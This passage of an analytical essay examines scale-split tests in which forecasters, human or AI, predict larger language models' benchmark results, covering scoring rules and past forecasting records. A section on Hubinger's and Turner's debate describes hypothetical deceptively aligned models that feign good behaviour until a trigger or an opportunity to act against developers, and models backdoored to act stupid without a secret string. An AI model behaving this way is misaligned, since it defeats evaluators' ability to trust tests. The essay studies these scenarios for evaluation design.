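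A developer's next model usually has a new training recipe as well as a larger scale. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) claims that the company's recipe is more than ten times as compute-efficient as those of leading open-weight base models. If recipes can differ that much, a new one might change behaviour as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. A developer who plans to change recipe and scale up tenfold might therefore want forecasts that also succeed across 30-fold or 100-fold gaps. Success under a fixed recipe would still not guarantee success under a new one.

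A wide gap in scale makes it harder to use the same training recipe for every model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10^22 FLOP needs about 180 billion tokens of text, and one trained with a hundred times the compute needs about 1.8 trillion. If the original dataset is smaller than that, the largest model must repeat text or train on new data.

The largest withheld model also accounts for most of the cost. The developer would need 1.43 × 10^24 FLOP in total to train models at gaps of 3, 10, 30 and 100, with 70 per cent of it going to the last. Magic says it spent about 0.5 million dollars on a run with half of GPT-3's training compute, and about 4 million on a run with ten times as much compute as the first. At those rates, the four models would cost roughly 4 million dollars, or a little over 1 million without the largest. The rates are based on Magic's own figures, which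 leave out failed runs and tuning.

An administrator could run the same design for a hundredth of the cost, less than 50,000 dollars at Magic's rates, by showing forecasters models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP. But models this small score at chance on many tasks, so the test would suit only behaviours that appear at small scales.

An administrator can avoid the cost of training by using existing models. With Delphi, an administrator could show models of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and withhold those at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23, which are larger by factors of about 3, 33 and 333. Van Adrichem and colleagues report three training runs for every compute budget except the largest. The administrator would have to choose models with similar numbers of tokens per parameter, because this ratio varies by design across the series. The 6.7-billion-parameter model on Marin's card trained on about one token per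 parameter, and the largest model on 24. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) offers another 255 public models, trained with 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP on three different collections of text. That range allows gaps of about a factor of 10, and an administrator could repeat the test for each collection to see whether the useful gap depends on the data.

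## Scoring the forecasts and reading the result

After the withheld models have run, a judge compares their results with the forecasts. How much the judge can learn depends on whether the administrator asked for the direction of change, a probability distribution over the score, or the larger model's answers to individual questions.

A forecast of direction is easy to grade but reveals little about the forecaster's skill. Of the ten prize tasks on which PaLM was scored by accuracy, nine had higher scores at 540 billion parameters than at 62 billion. A forecaster who always said "up" would have been right on those nine without knowing anything about the tasks, and would have received as much credit for Pattern Match Suppression, which rose by 0.1 points, as for Sig Figs, which rose by 33. If the administrator counts only changes of at least 5 points, "up" is still right on seven tasks.

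A distribution also shows how confident the forecaster is, and it can describe training runs that split into successes and failures.

Predictions for single questions are the most informative. Two forecasters might both expect a model to answer 67 of the 100 questions on the developer's copying benchmark correctly. One expects it to get all 50 questions where copying works and 17 of the 50 where copying fails, while the other expects it to get about two-thirds of each half. Only a prediction more detailed than the total can show which forecaster is wrong about the model.

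### Brier and logarithmic scores

Researchers use the Brier score to grade a model's answers, and a judge can use it to grade a forecaster. For a yes-or-no event it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Lower is better for both.

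Suppose the small models' scores on a task are falling. The baseline gives a 10 per cent chance that the larger model will reverse the decline, perhaps because one in ten earlier declines reversed across a similar gap. The forecaster puts the chance at 80 per cent.

| Outcome | Baseline, Brier | Forecaster, Brier | Baseline, logarithmic | Forecaster, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 0.81 | 0.04 | 2.30 | 0.22 |
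| No reversal | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 1.61 |

Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes that a reversal has a 70 per cent chance expects a Brier score of 0.21 if they say 70 per cent and 0.30 if they say 100. If the judge used the plain distance between p and o, the same person would do better on average by exaggerating, with an expected score of 0.30 for saying 100 and 0.42 for saying 70.

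The two scores differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event can't exceed 1, whereas the logarithmic score is infinite for a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. An administrator who uses the logarithmic score may want to limit probabilities to between 1 and 99 per cent.

The skill score compares a forecaster with the baseline:

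skill score = 1 − (forecaster's average score / baseline's average score)

A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who only matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse than the baseline gets a negative number. The score for a single task is erratic (in the example, 0.95 if the reversal happens and −63 if it doesn't), so the judge should average the Brier scores over all the tasks before dividing. If the same two probabilities applied to ten tasks and eight reversed, the average Brier scores would be 0.16 for the forecaster and 0.65 for the baseline, giving a skill score of 0.75. If only four reversed, the skill score would be −0.21. The forecaster beats the baseline when more than 45 per cent of the tasks reverse.

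A forecast of the score itself can divide 100 per cent among several ranges. These are two possible forecasts for the copying benchmark:

| Larger model's score | Baseline (%) | Forecaster (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45 | 5 | 5 |
| 45 to 60 | 75 | 20 |
| 60 to 75 | 15 | 50 |
| Above 75 | 5 | 25 |

If the model scores 67, the logarithmic scores are 1.90 for the baseline and 0.69 for the forecaster. But the forecaster would still get 0.69 if the other 50 per cent were all on the range below 45, far from the result. The ranked probability score takes this distance into account by treating each boundary as a yes-or-no question (will the score be below 45, below 60, below 75?) and averaging the Brier scores. It gives the baseline 0.215 and the forecaster 0.043, but the forecaster's score would worsen to 0.167 if the other 50 per cent were all below 45.

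For forecasts of single questions, the judge can average the Brier scores of all the predictions. Suppose the larger model does as expected and correctly answers 50 questions where copying works and 17 of the others. A forecaster who gave every question a 67 per cent chance scores 0.221. One who gave 100 per cent to the questions where copying works and 34 per cent to the others scores 0.112, about half the error, although both forecast the right total. But a fair baseline would also use the small models' answers. It could give 100 per cent to the questions that the 10^22 FLOP model got right and 10 per cent to the rest, which adds up to the trend's forecast of 55. This baseline scores 0.141, so the better forecaster's skill score is only 0.20.

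### How little one success proves

A forecaster could get a Brier score of 0.04 against the baseline's 0.81 by luck, since even the baseline gave a reversal a 10 per cent chance. If ten people each predict a reversal in a different, unrelated task, and the baseline's 10 per cent is correct for every task, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them will be right.

The logarithmic scores show how strongly the result favours one forecast over the other. The odds favouring the forecaster's account over the baseline's are multiplied by 8 (80 divided by 10) if there is a reversal and divided by 4.5 (90 divided by 20) if there is none. A judge who had given the forecaster's account a one in ten chance and the baseline's nine in ten would raise the forecaster's to slightly under one in two after a reversal.

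Ten successes would multiply the odds by about a billion if the tasks were independent. Ten tasks built on negation are not. If the larger model has learned to handle negation, all ten may reverse together, and the judge learns little more than from one. For n tasks whose results have an average correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent tasks is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten tasks with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones. Even at 0.1 they are worth only 5.3.

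Scores on tasks that share a cause may rise and fall together, so the judge can average the scores within each suspected cause and then count causes rather than tasks. A forecaster with an even chance of beating the baseline on each task would beat it on all 20 independent tasks about once in a million attempts. If the 20 tasks come from five causes, and the scores within each group rise and fall together, the chance is one in 32. A fault in the withheld model's training could also affect every task run on it, so repeating the test in another model family may add more evidence than another dozen tasks would.

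### How people have done at comparable forecasts

The best-documented human forecasts about AI concern progress over time rather than the effect of model size. Over time, developers change their data, training methods and prompts as well as model size.

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores that any system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected the record on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to rise from 6.9 to 12.7 per cent. It reached 50.3 per cent. They expected 57.1 per cent on MMLU, and the record was about 68. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. The MATH forecast missed by 37.6 points and a forecast of no change would have missed by 43.4, which gives a skill score of 0.13 on absolute error.

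The forecasting platform limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40 per cent chance that a wider distribution would have put the MMLU result inside his 90 per cent interval, but the MATH result would very likely have stayed outside. A scale test should not impose such a limit, particularly where some runs may succeed and others fail.

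Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) attributes the jump in the MATH record to Minerva, a model fine-tuned on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. A scale split with a fixed recipe would exclude such a change, so the miss is weak evidence about how well the same people would forecast a larger model in a known family. Steinhardt's own forecasts for the following year did much better, with the results falling at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He warns that this is a sample of two, and the two are not independent because GPT-4 set both records.

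A larger tournament began in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with strong records on general questions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that on four questions about AI, experts gave the eventual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent and superforecasters gave them 9.7 per cent. Across all 38 questions with known answers, some of which covered other subjects such as climate and weapons, individual forecasters did not beat a forecast of no change or one that extended a simple trend. The group's median forecast may have beaten the no-change forecast but did not beat the trend. These baselines did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

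Experts surveyed in late 2025 probably underestimated progress again. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. However, a reader commented on the post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14 per cent would solve five or more about one time in twenty, and the best of many models is more likely to score that high by chance. The experts erred in the same direction as in the earlier results, but this one benchmark is weak evidence of the size of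 the error.

Forecasts of progress over time are sometimes accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers and expecting rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. Their median forecasts were 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified (programming), 13 too low on OSWorld (computer use) and 20 too low on Cybench (cybersecurity). Across these four benchmarks, their skill score against "no change" is about 0.75 if the starting point is the scores listed when the survey opened, and 0.67 if it includes the scores of OpenAI's o3, which appeared around the same time. Epoch AI does not compare the forecasts with a fitted trend, the baseline that matters most in a scale test.

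### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can make far more predictions than people can. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) had language models predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. For example, given descriptions of two methods for breaking a model's safeguards, the forecaster predicts which one succeeds more often. These forecasts compare ideas rather than predict how results change with scale or time, although some of the test ideas were newer than any in the training data.

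The researchers extracted pairs of ideas and their results from conference papers. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool that searches older papers. The system was right on 77 per cent of 1,585 test pairs, while models without this fine-tuning did little better than chance, even with the search tool. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the two ideas, so the scores may slightly understate some models' ability to predict results.

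On 45 pairs about language models, the system got 29 right and a majority vote of five experts got 22. Choosing the best expert on each topic after the fact gave 27. On 33 pairs of unpublished ideas, the system got 21 right. Someone guessing would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time, so this result is only suggestive. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models can match or beat frontier models on a similar task.

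The experts spent an average of nine minutes on each prediction. At that rate, one person would need 150 hours to predict a larger model's answers to 1,000 questions, so AI systems will probably have to make forecasts that detailed.

Wen and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 scored 77 per cent when fine-tuned on the outcomes alone, but 48 per cent when trained to write out its reasoning first. That training used the model's own explanations that had led to right answers, and they suspect that these were often unsound. They checked whether the better system relied on superficial features, for example by adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, and found it fairly robust. It did somewhat worse when the longer idea was the loser, and they could not rule out other shortcuts.

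The evidence on general forecasting is more disputed. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test mostly about world events. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. Its objection still applies to scale tests, where the judge should have people and AI systems forecast the same tasks at the same time.

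### Hubinger's objections and Turner's replies

A forecaster can earn a high skill score on many independent tasks without understanding the model. Evan Hubinger raised two objections to prediction tests in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, and repeated them in reply to a proposal that Alex Turner (2023) made in *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*

Turner's test requires much more detailed predictions than forecasting benchmark scores does. A government supplies hundreds of prompts, and the developer must predict its model's next-token probabilities within a fixed tolerance, without running the model. Turner admitted that the test might be too strict. He thought passing it would probably take serious work even for a two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters.

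Hubinger's first objection was that training a similar model can substitute for understanding. Turner replied that his rules already prevent this, because developers may not use any AI whose outputs they cannot predict to the same standard. He added that this rule would need tightening, since someone who understands each of several systems may not understand what they do together.

In a scale test, the forecaster has similar models by design. Anyone can get the trend baseline by training such models and looking at their scores, so a skill score against this baseline already removes most of the credit that worried Hubinger. Turner's rule could remove more of it. For example, a forecaster might have to predict the 10^21 FLOP model's results from those at 10^20, and then the 10^22 model's results from both, before using the 10^21 or 10^22 results to forecast the 10^23 model's.

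The second objection is that success on cases we can test may not carry over to the cases that matter, some of which are impossible to test. For example, a model could behave well until it saw the factors of RSA-2048, and no tester could show it those factors because nobody has factored this 617-digit number. Hubinger also described a superintelligent model that pretends to be an ordinary text predictor while it waits for an opportunity to act against its developers. Anyone with a good enough text predictor could forecast this model's behaviour during testing, but their forecasts would be completely wrong once the opportunity came.

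Turner doubted that training would produce models like these. He expected that very precise predictions over varied prompts would require some grasp of the model's internal workings, though he was unsure how much. He also envisioned a gradual process where developers would be allowed to train larger models only after predicting the previous ones, so nobody would begin with a superintelligence. Hubinger answered that a guess about which models are realistic isn't a strong enough reason to declare a model safe. Turner agreed, and in June 2023 he withdrew the claim that passing his test would be sufficient for safety, though he still considered the test useful alongside others. In March 2024 he stopped endorsing the post altogether, this time because he no longer believed in deceptive alignment (a model feigning good behaviour in pursuit of its own goals).

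The gradual process Turner described is a series of scale splits. Each step gives the forecaster practice on a model only moderately larger than those they have already predicted, which is an advantage over one large jump in scale. But the trend on several of the prize tasks reversed across a small gap in scale, so success at earlier steps doesn't guarantee success at the next.

Hubinger's second objection is weaker for forecasts of capability. He argues that a model would struggle to hide an ability if developers fine-tuned it on the relevant task, but could easily pretend to be well-behaved. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) he repeats that behavioural tests would probably be enough for capabilities but not for alignment. A good record of forecasting arithmetic scores would therefore be better evidence about the next model's arithmetic than about its unobserved behaviour.

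Another problem, raised by a commenter on Turner's post, is that developers could make their own models easier to predict. They could train a model to act stupid unless the prompt began with a secret string, then correctly predict stupid answers. Turner shared this concern. A developer in a scale test could do something similar, because it trains the larger model after making the forecast and could adjust the training until the model matches its forecast. The judge, who should already have the training recipe, must therefore check that the developer followed it.

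### Checks that separate insight from curve fitting

Comparing a forecaster's errors with and without the small models' scores on the task shows how much the forecaster relies on extrapolating those scores. People can't forget the scores once they have seen them, so they should forecast without them first and then revise. An AI system can make the two forecasts in separate sessions. Suppose the trend baseline has an average error of 12 points. A forecaster whose average error is 6 points with the scores and 7 without them must be drawing on something other than the trend. If the errors are instead 9 and 25 points, the forecaster's skill is mostly in extrapolating the scores.

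The version without the curve matters because a forecaster who sees a baseline can copy it and match its score. Doing better is hard, as ForecastBench has shown. On some of its questions, forecasters see the current prediction-market price. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The copier line* that, by August 2026, 442 of the forecasters with enough answered questions had done worse than that price. None had clearly beaten it, after allowing for the 527 forecasters tested.

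An administrator could also give an AI forecaster a false curve taken from another task. If its forecast follows the false curve, the forecaster is extrapolating, whatever reasons it gives. If it doesn't, the forecaster may be using its knowledge of the task, or it may have recognised the task and remembered published scores. These comparisons therefore only partly show where a forecast came from.

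Forecasters should also submit their reasons in advance, so that a judge can examine them as Chan suggests. Steinhardt did this for his 2023 forecasts of progress over time. He listed possible sources of improvement on MATH with an estimate for each, and thought they could easily add up to 14 points. The actual gain was 18 points. Many of the sources he listed did contribute, but he had forgotten that larger models also train on more data. He notes that even a correct number would have been misleading if he had credited better prompts for a gain that came from larger models. But he graded his own reasons and had to guess how much each source had contributed. In a scale test, forecasters should name measurements that somebody else can make to check their reasons.

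An AI system's stated reasoning may have little to do with how it reached its number, so the reasoning alone is not enough. A stronger check is to test what else should happen if the explanation is right. The developer's copying hypothesis implies that the larger model will do much better on the 50 conflicting questions if the worked examples no longer form a pattern. The forecaster should say how much better before the model runs. The administrator should either withhold the small models' scores on the altered prompts, or fit a trend to those scores as well and give credit only if the forecast beats it.

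A test can also intervene on the training data. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with negated examples, a forecaster who claims to understand the recovery could predict the model size at which it will happen for an untried proportion of negated examples, and an administrator could check the answer cheaply. In a comment on *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger suggests asking developers to remove an unwanted behaviour only by removing examples from the training data. Success would show that they know what the model learns from its data, though he concedes that retraining a frontier model for this purpose looks too expensive. Turner suggests a cheaper intervention: disabling parts of the network and asking forecasters to predict the effect. Forecasters could not pass that test just by knowing what ordinary text looks like.

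The judge can combine such a result with the original forecast. Suppose the forecaster correctly predicted that the larger model would reverse a decline, which multiplies the odds in the forecaster's favour by 8. If the forecaster's explanation is right, there is a 90 per cent chance that removing the pattern from the prompt will raise the score by at least 20 points. If the explanation is wrong and the forecast was a lucky guess, the chance is 30 per cent. A rise of that size multiplies the odds by another 3, to 24 in total. If the score doesn't rise that much, the judge divides the original 8 by 7, leaving about 1.1, which removes almost all the credit for predicting the reversal.
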